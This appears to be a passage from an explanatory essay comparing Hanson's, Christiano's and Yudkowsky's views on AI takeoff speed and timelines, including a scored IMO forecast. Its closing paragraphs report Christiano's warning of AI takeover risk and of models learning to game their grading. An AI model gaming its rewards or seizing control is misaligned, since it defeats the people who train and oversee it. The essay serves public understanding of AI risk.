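Some of Hanson's reasons for calm have weakened. He observed in *Foom Update* (2022) that the new systems did basically no self-reflection or self-improvement, but by 2026 agents were rewriting their own scaffolds and models were writing most of the code at leading laboratories. He said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019) that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later. That advice made sense if advanced AI was many decades away, but it would have been harmful if the shorter forecasts of 2026 are right.

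### Gradual progress on a short schedule

Christiano also disagrees with Yudkowsky about takeoff, but he expects AI to transform the world much sooner than Hanson does. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

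Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. People will already be using the weaker AI to make money and do research, so the better one will arrive after the economy and research have already sped up. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was the gap between chimpanzees and humans, where a fairly small change in the brain seemed to make an enormous difference. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies are deliberately trying to improve useful abilities and so are less likely to miss such a large gain.

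When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in late 2021, they had trouble agreeing on what would count as evidence. Yudkowsky kept saying that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who held Christiano's view, which frustrated Christiano. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano gave too few concrete examples of what his view allowed. They did find one event to which they gave different probabilities, an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano at about 8%.

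In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level results. Longterm Wiki marks Yudkowsky's forecast as correct, which is generous for an event he had called 16% likely. A better way to score it is to divide one probability by the other:

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

Someone who had trusted both men equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. This is a small gain for him, and both men had thought the result unlikely.

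The result provides little evidence about the stage of AI development on which they differ most. In 2021 Yudkowsky strongly predicted that AI would take off once it was well above the level of John von Neumann, but said he was less sure about anything lower. Present systems surpass people at some kinds of research but still need them for much of the rest, so that prediction hasn't clearly been tested. Christiano's economic test hasn't been met either, since world output has never grown by 19% in a year.

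Christiano has criticized Yudkowsky's view that real AI would probably come from a small group instead of a large industry. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the forecast can't have failed yet, because AI with fully general human abilities doesn't exist. Strictly speaking they have a point, but the cost of training leading models has made a small group a much less likely source of such AI.

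Disagreement about whether progress will be gradual or sudden is also weak evidence about its timing. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as getting a bit more useful every month for years, yet reports that in early 2026 many experts began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo warns that people often talk past each other when they use abstractions like "fast versus slow takeoff".

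In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. These dangers don't depend on a sudden jump in ability, because steady but very fast improvement may also leave people too little time to fix the problem.

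The warning is harder to reconcile with Christiano's economic test. If AI took over before the end of 2029, the world economy would almost certainly not have had time to complete a four-year doubling first. AI's abilities might have grown smoothly while most of their effect on the world came late and all at once. Christiano would then have been right about how AI improved, but to most people the change would have looked more like the takeoff Yudkowsky described.
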